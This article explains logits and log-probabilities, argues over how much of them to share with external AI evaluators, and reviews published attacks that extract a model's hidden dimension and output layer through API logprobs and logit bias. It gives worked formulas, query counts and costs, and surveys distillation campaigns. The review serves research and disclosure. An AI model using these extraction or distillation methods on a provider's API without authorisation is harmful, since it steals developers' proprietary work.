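# Restricting logit and log-probability access for external evaluators of AI models

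## What are logits and log-probabilities, and who wants to see them?

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one piece according to those probabilities. Log-probabilities, or logprobs, are the logarithms of these probabilities. The user of a commercial chatbot sees only the chosen piece. The logits and logprobs stay on the developer's servers unless the developer shares some of them, and developers share less than they used to. Independent testers and people who want to copy the model both want these numbers, largely because they measure the model more finely than its text does.

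### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can read and write. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens and that of Meta's first LLaMA models at 32,000. They write the whole computation in one line:

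$$f(p) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

Here $p$ is the text so far and $g$ is all of the neural network except its last layer. The output of $g$ is the hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. This vector is the last layer's only input. The last layer is the output projection matrix $W$, which multiplies the hidden vector to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

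The hidden vector is shorter than the list of logits it determines. In the LLaMA models, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while there are 32,000 logits. This difference makes it possible to recover $W$ from a model's answers.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

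The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Take an invented model with a vocabulary of only four tokens, which has just read "The capital of Australia is":

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability after a bias of +3 on "Perth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.644 | −0.440 | 0.399 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.237 | −1.440 | 0.147 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.087 | −2.440 | 0.054 |
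| Perth | −1 | 0.032 | −3.440 | 0.399 |

The four exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and their sum is 11.475. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the third column, which is the full distribution at this position, meaning the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for more likely tokens.

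The second and fourth columns differ by 2.440, the logarithm of 11.475, in every row. In any model, the difference at a given position is the same for every token. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, describes the step from logits to logprobs as a shift by a shared constant. Adding a constant to every logit changes no probability, so the logprobs of the whole vocabulary contain everything that affects the model's behaviour at that position. For most purposes, the number of tokens an interface covers therefore matters much more than whether it returns logits or logprobs.

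Most systems let the user set a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the invented model's probability for "Canberra" rises from 0.644 to 0.865, and its answers become less varied. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) follow the usual convention of defining logprobs at temperature 1. They also sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the logprob of a given token varied around its average. Other customers' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware can slightly change the arithmetic. Because logprobs from a commercial service are noisy, careful testers repeat the measurement.

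### Four features of an interface

Programs use commercial models through an application programming interface (API). The program sends text and some settings, and the API returns the model's continuation. Developers and testers disagree over four optional features of these APIs.

In the simplest of them, the API returns the logprob of each token the model generated. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, describes a setting named "logprobs" that turns this on. If the invented model answers "Canberra", the response also contains −0.440, so the user learns that the answer had a probability of 0.644.

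With top-k output, the API also lists the k most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs. OpenAI's chat interface allows up to 20. The older interface, described in OpenAI's *Create completion*, allows up to 5, plus the token drawn if it is not among them. Few if any commercial services return the full distribution. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suppose that the main reason is size, since sending 100,000 numbers for every token of an answer takes a lot of bandwidth, and that fear of abuse may be another.

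A top-2 output from the invented model would list "Canberra" at 0.644 and "Sydney" at 0.237. The user can work out that the remaining tokens share 0.119, but not how they share it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which inferred models' opinions from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, faced this problem whenever an answer's letter was not on the list. At the time, OpenAI returned up to 100 tokens and the Israeli company AI21 Labs up to 10. The paper assigned the missing answer either all the missing probability or the lowest probability on the list, whichever was smaller. For "Perth" that rule gives 0.119, nearly four times the true value. The rule gives only an upper bound. The true probability could be a millionth, and a tester looking for rare behaviour needs to know whether it is closer to that or to a tenth.

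Logit bias lets the user change the logits. The user chooses some tokens and a number for each, and the API adds each number to that token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and describes the extremes as a way to ban or force a token. A bias of +3 on "Perth" raises its logit from −1 to 2, the same as "Canberra". The last column of the table shows the resulting probabilities.

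"Perth" is now in the top two, so the user can work out its original probability, a use of the feature that its designers may not have intended. If the API computes the returned logprobs after adding the bias, the user sees equal logprobs for "Perth" and "Canberra". The user knows that the bias added 3 to the logit of "Perth", so its real logit is 3 below that of "Canberra". Multiplying the probability of "Canberra", 0.644, by $e^{-3}$ gives 0.032, the probability of "Perth" that was missing from the truncated list.

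*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) used the logit bias setting in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to get log-probabilities for particular answers, such as "true" and "false" in various capitalisations. This use was innocent, but someone who repeats the method for every token in the vocabulary gets the full distribution and can then use it to recover model weights.

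The fourth feature is text scoring. The user supplies a finished text, and the API returns the logprob of each of its tokens given the tokens before it. The sum is the logprob of the whole text:

$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Scoring a text takes the provider little computation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that a single pass through the network yields the logits at every position of the input, because such models are trained that way. OpenAI once offered text scoring through its older interface, where users could combine "logprobs" with "echo", a setting that makes the API return the prompt along with the completion. The chat interface has no "echo". Google's interfaces for its LaMDA and PaLM models had their own scoring mode, which the theory-of-mind experimenters used to get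 their candidates' logprobs directly.

Text scoring returns one logprob per token, as the plainest feature does, but it can score a text that the model would not have written, while the logprobs of generated tokens describe only the model's own output. Suppose a passage has 20 tokens, each with the probability of "Perth", 0.032. The chance that the model produces the passage unprompted is about 1 in $10^{30}$, so nobody will ever see it by sampling, but one scoring request returns its logprob of −68.8. Testers need this kind of number to estimate how likely a model is to give one particular dangerous instruction, or to check whether it may have been trained on a certain news article.

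Top-k output can replace scoring only when the text of interest is a single likely token. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) required the probability of specified target texts, which closed APIs would not supply. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the paper therefore rephrased 120 cases as yes-or-no questions and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. It describes the result as a weaker proxy, not equivalent to the main test. In five cases the comparison failed because one of the two words was missing from the top-k list.

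Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are published, avoids these problems. Serving software for such models commonly returns logprobs for both generated and supplied text, as in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* example. Commercial access is patchy. Chauvin and colleagues tested the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned any logprobs, between 5 and 20 per position. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that earlier closed flagships returned logprobs without difficulty, that the lists have since become shorter, and that the newest release in several model families makes tests that rely on logprobs impossible. Without logprobs, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), evaluators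 can ask the model in words or estimate probabilities by sampling many times, but they lose the efficiency of a single pass.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Software testers have long classified their work by how much of a system they can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies this distinction to AI. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities from which the model samples. White-box access gives the tester full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change inside the network would alter its output), and allows them to train the model further.

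Access to logits and logprobs is a form of grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies logits this way in its glossary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and reserves "white-box" for testers who can change the logits as well as read them. Usage varies, though. Carlini and colleagues call the models they attacked "black-box" even though the APIs returned logprobs. That makes sense from an attacker's point of view, since any paying customer could get them, but it can mislead a reader who compares their paper with the literature on audits, where black-box testing usually means working from text alone.

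### The tester and the copier

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model. Brundage and colleagues describe a small field made up of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Academic groups also do a good deal of testing, mostly through the same public APIs as everyone else. Evaluators want probabilities to measure what a model can do and whether its confidence matches how often it is right (calibration). They also want them to test whether a given text was in the training data (membership inference), to check which model a provider is really running, and to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to turn up in a few thousand samples.

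Logits and log-probabilities can help people copy a model as well as test it. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated both uses in one paper. They estimated the undisclosed hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 from its outputs, and showed how a customer could use the same mathematics to identify the model behind an API. Carlini and colleagues went further and recovered actual weights, a case of model extraction. Full probabilities also help with distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model to imitate another's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to see the leak as a feature because it lets outsiders hold providers to account, but a developer that has spent heavily on training may disagree. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, asks providers to return logprobs especially for open-weight and non-frontier models, "where model stealing isn't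 a threat". That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the closed frontier models that government institutes and safety organisations most need to test.

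## How can a model's output probabilities reveal its weights?

An outsider who collects enough of a model's logits can calculate the layer of weights that produced them. Carlini and colleagues discovered this in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the interfaces behind products like ChatGPT. By November they had a working attack. They warned the affected companies in December, waited the customary 90 days, and published in March 2024, after Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces.

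Earlier attacks of this kind started at a network's input and worked towards the output. An attacker would change the input by a tiny amount, observe how the output changed, and deduce the weights in between. This worked on small networks of a simple type, but it fails on a language model because the input consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues started with the last layer instead.

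### Counting the hidden dimension

The logits for a prompt $p$ are $W \cdot g(p)$, where $W$ is the output projection matrix and $g(p)$ is the hidden vector. Only $g(p)$ changes from one prompt to the next, so if the hidden dimension is $h$, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, its lists of 100,000 logits all lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

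Suppose that the four-token model from the previous section has a hidden dimension of 2 and the following matrix, with rows for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. On the prompt about Australia's capital its hidden vector is (1, 2), which gives the logits in the earlier table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\2&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

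A second prompt with the hidden vector (1, 0) gives the logits (0, 1, 2, 1). A third, with (2, 2), gives (2, 2, 2, 0), which is the sum of the first two lists. Any further prompt will also give a combination of those two. Someone who sees only the logits can notice this pattern and conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

The attack on a real model does the same with thousands of prompts. The logits for $n$ prompts form the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the corresponding hidden vectors form the columns of a matrix $H$, so $Q = W \cdot H$. The rank of $Q$, which is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others, cannot exceed $h$. It equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, and with more than $h$ random prompts they almost always do.

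Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a size, called its singular value. Directions that come from the model have large singular values, and those that come from rounding have very small ones. The attacker sorts the values and looks for a sharp drop, where one value is many times larger than the next. Carlini and colleagues show this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The drop appears only when they use more than 2,048 prompts, and it stays almost exactly at the 2,048th value however many more they add.

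Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on six open models, the largest of them LLaMA 65B. For five of them, its count of the model's dimensions was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but gave a count of 757. They examined the model and found that it uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. The missing ones appeared at higher precision, but they were far weaker than the rest. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than it was designed to have.

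An attacker can also use the singular values to tell which of two common types of normalisation a model applies just before its last layer. One type, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the hidden vector, which removes one dimension. If the attacker subtracts the average response from all the others and the number of large singular values falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. OpenAI's ada and babbage both gave this result. The team could not run the test on GPT-3.5 because they had deleted that data before they thought of the test.

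### From the dimension to the matrix

The same decomposition yields the weights. The SVD writes $Q$ as a product of three matrices, $Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Keep only the $h$ large ones and multiply both sides by $V$. Since $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix, it drops out:

$$U\Sigma = Q V = W \cdot (H V) = W \cdot G$$

The attacker knows $U$ and $\Sigma$, so the attacker now has $W$ multiplied by $G$, an unknown matrix with $h$ rows and $h$ columns.

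Output probabilities cannot reveal the weights exactly, because models with different weights can give identical logits. In the four-token example, doubling the first column of the matrix and halving the first entry of every hidden vector changes no logit. Replacing $W$ with $WG$, for any invertible matrix $G$, also leaves the logits unchanged if the rest of the network compensates. Carlini and colleagues prove that no amount of querying can recover $W$ exactly from a transformer, the design that nearly all language models use.

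An attacker can remove some of this uncertainty by using the normalisation step, which gives all hidden vectors the same length. The vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which $W$ stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the shape of the ellipsoid knows $W$ up to a rotation, and no method that uses only logits can do better. The shape has $h(h+1)/2$ unknowns, or about 8.4 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the attacker needs at least one full logit vector for each. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They estimate that the attack takes on the order of $h^3 \log h$ queries and $h^6$ computing time, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. They consider the attack infeasible for production models with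 the methods now known.

The attack also recovers only one layer. An attacker who has $W \cdot G$ can also compute the hidden vectors, up to the same uncertainty, but can't use them to recover the layer below in the same way. The argument about rank holds only for a plain matrix multiplication, and the layers below contain non-linear steps. Carlini and colleagues say that a single such step breaks the attack, and that it probably can't be extended to a whole model.

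Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, suggests that better techniques alone may not overcome this difficulty. In a toy network, Khilar could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of the layer below without changing any output, so no attacker could recover those weights from the outputs. The proportion means little for real models because it follows from Khilar's choice to let the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 directions, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic networks to others. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) makes some theoretical progress on when queries can recover the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, but it uses a simplified setting and, by its own account, has no immediate implications.

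### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

The attack described so far uses the full list of logits, which no commercial interface provided. On OpenAI's interface, an attacker could rebuild that list by combining top-5 logprobs with logit bias.

Take the most likely token as a reference and write its logit as $z_R$. To learn the logit $z_i$ of some unlikely token, add a bias $B$ to it, large enough to bring it into the top five. The interface now returns logprobs for both tokens. Each is the token's logit, bias included, minus the logarithm of the same sum $S$:

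$$y_R = z_R - \log S \qquad\qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

The bias has changed $S$, and the attacker does not know its value. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the four-token model, with "Canberra" as the reference, adding a bias of 10 to "Perth" makes the logits 2, 1, 0 and 9. The interface returns log-probabilities of about −7.001 for "Canberra" and −0.001 for "Perth". Subtracting the second from the first gives −7, and adding the bias gives 3, the true gap between the original logits of 2 and −1. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before $B$, which would give −17. This appears to be a typo, since their attack worked and the equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues' paper from the same month has the right sign.

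The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query reveals four new logits, or 0.25 queries per logit. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. The attacker then knows how each logit differs from the reference, but not the constant they all share. Subtracting the average from each list removes that constant without raising the rank, and the attacker can then run the SVD.

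Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, each query can yield five logits without the reference. This should take fewer queries, but it worked worse in practice because a large bias gives the boosted tokens nearly all of the probability, and the formula then depends on a tiny remainder that rounding destroys.

### One logprob, or none

An interface could show only the single most likely token and allow only a bias of 0 or −1. Carlini and colleagues thought this tighter than anything a company would really do, and the attack survives it. Lowering the logit of one unlikely token frees a little probability, and the top token receives a share. If $y$ is the top token's logprob before the change and $y'$ its logprob afterwards, the unlikely token's probability is

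$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

With a bias of −1 on "Perth", the logprob of "Canberra" rises from −0.4402 to −0.4197, and the formula correctly returns 0.032 as the probability of "Perth". This method's weakness is that the attacker must infer a small probability from a very small change in logprob. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the change would be in the seventh decimal place.

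An interface that returns no logprobs still leaks the logits if it accepts a logit bias. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so a user can search for the smallest bias that makes it pick "Perth". That bias equals the gap between the highest logit and the logit for "Perth". If a bias of 5 is enough and 2.5 is too small, the user tries 3.75 next. Each query halves the range, and the search converges on 3. A better version biases up to 300 tokens at once. The chosen token's biased logit must be at least as high as all the others, so each reply constrains the logits of every token in the group. The most efficient version sets the biases so that each token has a similar chance of being chosen.

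The table gives the precision and cost that Carlini and colleagues measured. A precision of 23 bits means an error of about one part in eight million.

| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Reference token, four logits per query | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 logprobs | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
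| Chosen token only | Search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Search, many tokens at a time | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Chosen token only | The same, with balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Without logprobs, the attack thus needs about 15 times as many queries and loses five bits of precision. A chosen token carries little information, at most about eight bits if the attacker is comparing 300 tokens, and Carlini and colleagues calculate that their best method is within a factor of two of the theoretical limit. A company that removes logprobs but keeps logit bias therefore relies on the price of queries for protection. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs its interface returned, which blocked the reference-token method. The search still worked. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes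 how a user of OpenAI's interface could combine it with the top token's logprob to get the logprob of any other token. Companies such as Anthropic that had never offered logit bias were not vulnerable to any of these methods.

### What it cost on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They chose these five because OpenAI had given permission in advance. They used the reference-token method throughout.

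| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the team also compared the stolen matrix with the real one, using the $G$ that gave the best fit. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights in their tests on open models. To keep the weights secure, the team did not extract the other three matrices and instead estimated the cost of doing so from the models' size. They left the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models out of the paper at OpenAI's request,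 and afterwards deleted all the data from the attack.

Finding the hidden dimension $h$ takes fewer queries than recovering the matrix because the attacker does not need logits for every token. The logits of slightly more than $h$ tokens have the same rank as the full list. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, finding the dimension takes roughly 17 million logits, or about 4 million queries. Recovering the matrix takes roughly 410 million logits, or about 100 million queries.

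Finlayson and colleagues independently developed much the same attack and tried it on a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The interface gave different results for the same query, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens without a bias in every query. The gap between those two logprobs differed from copy to copy, so they could use it to identify which copy had answered and keep each copy's data separate. They estimated that recovering the whole output space of such a model this way would cost about $2,700, close to Carlini and colleagues' figure for one of the GPT-3.5 models.

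The singular values computed from nearly 6,000 full distributions drop between 4,600 and 4,650. The published estimate of 4,096 dimensions is an inference from that drop. Designers usually choose powers of two, and errors can only add dimensions, so about 500 corrupted responses would make a model with 4,096 dimensions look like one with 4,600. This explanation is plausible, but a clean measurement would have shown the drop at 4,096. Carlini and colleagues have a confirmed figure for an earlier version but cannot publish it, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

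Finlayson and colleagues also used the hidden dimension as a rough clue to the model's size. They guessed that the model used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. They add that the total could be much higher if only part of the network is active at a time, as in the mixture-of-experts design.

### Number formats from 20 logprobs

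A list of logprobs from a single query can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. Formats differ in how closely spaced their values are. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.008 apart in the 16-bit format BF16, which takes less computing power. Zhang and colleagues showed at the ICLR conference in 2026 how to identify the format from the top 20 logprobs.

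Interfaces usually return logprobs in FP32 whatever format the model uses internally, so that format is not directly visible. But the logprobs differ from the logits only by the shared constant. If the logits are in BF16, the first one must be one of 65,536 possible values, and Zhang and colleagues try them all. Each guess implies a value for the constant. If the guess is correct, adding that constant to the other 19 logprobs also gives numbers that BF16 can represent. In one of their examples, adding 3.1374 to the logprobs −1.0124 and −2.3718 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, which are both BF16 numbers, and the remaining logprobs fit as well.

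In most cases, the method is very unlikely to give a wrong answer by chance. A BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the much coarser 8-bit formats, so the chance that 20 BF16 numbers all fit is around 1 in $10^{30}$. The two 8-bit formats are harder to tell apart, and in tests on a small open model the method identified one as the other 11% of the time.

In tests with 100 simple prompts per model, the logits of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to be FP32, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to be BF16. The companies have not confirmed this, and the result covers only the final logits, so the rest of the network may use other formats. Rescaling in FP32 just before the last step would also hide a coarser format. Zhang and colleagues call the leak relatively minor and of little use to an attacker. It may matter more to customers, because the same test could reveal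 that a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper version of a model.

### How far extraction reaches now

A later attack, NightVision, does not need logit bias, but it can take up to a million samples per prompt. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which assumes an interface that returns only the logprob of the token just drawn. An attacker therefore sees a token's logprob only when the model happens to choose that token. To get a wider range of tokens, the attacker uses strange prompts, such as mixtures of Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, that make the next token hard to predict, and samples at a temperature of 2, which spreads the choices further. The attacker then keeps the tokens that have turned up for all of a large group of prompts, arranges their logprobs in a matrix, and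 looks for the drop.

On 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The attack needs between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ tokens per model, which makes it 12 to 190 times as expensive as Carlini and colleagues' method. At one dollar per million tokens, the median attack would cost about $400,000 and would estimate only the hidden dimension, without recovering any weights. NightVision also estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters from how long the model takes to respond to long prompts. These estimates were off by about half for models above 3 billion parameters and by more than 100% for many smaller ones. Ellis and colleagues correctly conclude that current interfaces do not fully hide a model's architecture, but few attackers would pay this much for such rough estimates.

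*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes a leak in the opposite case, where the interface accepts a bias and returns only the chosen token. Earlier attacks could recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit has no effect in exact arithmetic. But computers round numbers, and in FP32 the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. A tiny extra bias can therefore decide between two tokens when their biased logits are just below 32, but be lost to rounding when they are just above it. By observing which token is chosen, an attacker can find the logits' actual values, not just their differences. Under the paper's assumptions, recovering a pair of logits takes at most 52 queries.

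Chen and Gong tested this with three widely used programs for serving models, and an extended version of the method succeeded on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model with each program. In a separate experiment, they extracted the entire last layer of a small pretrained model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, up to the usual unknown $G$. The error per weight was about one in a million. This is the most precise extraction so far, and it used no probabilities, but it depended on the model giving the same logits every time for the same input. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's logprobs varied from one request to the next, which suggests that a commercial service would be much harder to attack.

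*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines whether low rank extends beyond the last layer, using a much larger table of logits. The table has a row for each opening text and a column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation. For modern models, this table has approximately low rank, although nothing in the design of a transformer obviously forces it to. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that if the rank is exactly $d$, the row for any opening is a weighted sum of the rows for $d$ well-chosen openings.

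An attacker can also copy the behaviour of the whole model without recovering its weights. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) cites a proof that this takes only polynomial time if the attacker sees the full distribution at each step and the rank is low. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but it can still be far too long in practice. The same paper shows that when the attacker sees only top-k logprobs, the probability missing from the list determines the uncertainty at each position.

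### How much harm does one stolen layer do?

Carlini and colleagues write that there appear to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, and they leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than ordinary distillation does. They argue that the result matters mainly because of what might come next. Their attack was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer. The layer might help with other attacks, and the hidden dimension gives some indication of a model's size.

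The last layer alone is of little use to a competitor. If gpt-3.5-turbo did have 4,096 dimensions and 7 billion parameters, the matrix would hold about 6% of its weights. Those weights convert that model's hidden vectors into logits, and the part of the network that computes the vectors stays secret. A competitor could not expect to improve its own model by adding the matrix. The hidden dimension may be more useful to a competitor than these weights, and OpenAI's request to keep it out of the paper suggests that the company thought it worth protecting.

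Finlayson and colleagues welcome the leak as an aid to accountability and see no need for companies to change their interfaces, but their own results contain the best reason to do so. Once an attacker knows the space in which a model's logits lie, about $h$ of them determine all the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries needed for a full distribution from 20,000 or more to about 800. The attacker has to find the space only once and can share it with anyone. Full distributions are useful for training an imitation of the model and for working out prompts that a company wants to keep hidden. Finlayson and colleagues reply that both threats already existed and that their method only makes them cheaper. But for someone who wants to copy a model, needing 25 times fewer queries is probably worth more than the stolen layer.

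## What else can be copied or inferred from log-probabilities?

A company can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by using distillation. It trains its own model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distills them without permission.

### Learning from a full distribution

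The student can learn from the teacher's full distribution at each position, or only from the token the teacher wrote. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives a loss for each case, meaning a number that training tries to reduce. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$, $q_i$ is the student's, and $a$ is the token the teacher wrote, the losses at one position are:

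$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_a$$

The soft loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages it over all positions in a text.

The invented model that completes "The capital of Australia is" can serve as the teacher for a student that starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four tokens. Training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. With the teacher's full distribution as the target, the pushes are +0.394 for "Canberra", −0.013 for "Sydney", −0.163 for "Melbourne" and −0.218 for "Perth". If the student is trained only on the word "Canberra", the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others, so the pushes are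 +0.75 for "Canberra" and −0.25 for each of the rest. The student then doesn't learn that "Sydney" is a likelier answer than "Perth". In 24% of queries the teacher writes "Sydney", and training on that word lowers the student's logit for "Canberra".

Over many queries these errors cancel out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is because the average hard loss equals the soft loss plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the teacher's choices are. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so reducing one loss reduces the other. Using the full distribution takes fewer queries. To estimate the 0.032 probability of "Perth" to within about 10% from text alone, a distiller would need to ask the same question about 3,000 times. In practice the saving is much smaller, because distillers ask many different questions and the student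 generalises across them.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces this kind of distillation to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which includes the classic measurement of the gain, from speech recognition. A network trained on 3% of a speech data set classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly when it learned from ordinary labels, and 57.0% when it learned from the full probabilities of a model that had seen all the data. The second result is close to the 58.9% of a network trained on the whole data set. This large gain doesn't carry over directly to commercial language models, because the distiller's alternative to full distributions there is long answers written by the teacher, which already contain much more information than one label.

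A competitor may also be unable to use the probabilities directly, because the soft loss compares the two models token by token and, in its simple form, requires them to share a vocabulary. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens contains only 13,324 of Llama 2's 32,000. Text doesn't have this problem, since any model can split it into its own tokens.

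Probabilities may be most useful in a variant that *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes, in which the student writes a text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every point in it. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which the teacher's answers might never cover. The method requires an interface that returns distributions for text the user supplies, and many closed models don't offer one.

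### Distillation from text alone

The distillation campaigns that developers reported in 2026 show how much a competitor can copy without log-probabilities. Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case because, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, it has never returned logprobs, so anyone who distilled it had to work from its text. Even in the interface Anthropic offers for programs written for OpenAI's, the settings for logprobs, top-k logprobs and logit bias are listed as "Ignored" in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation.

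Several companies did so on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

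| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
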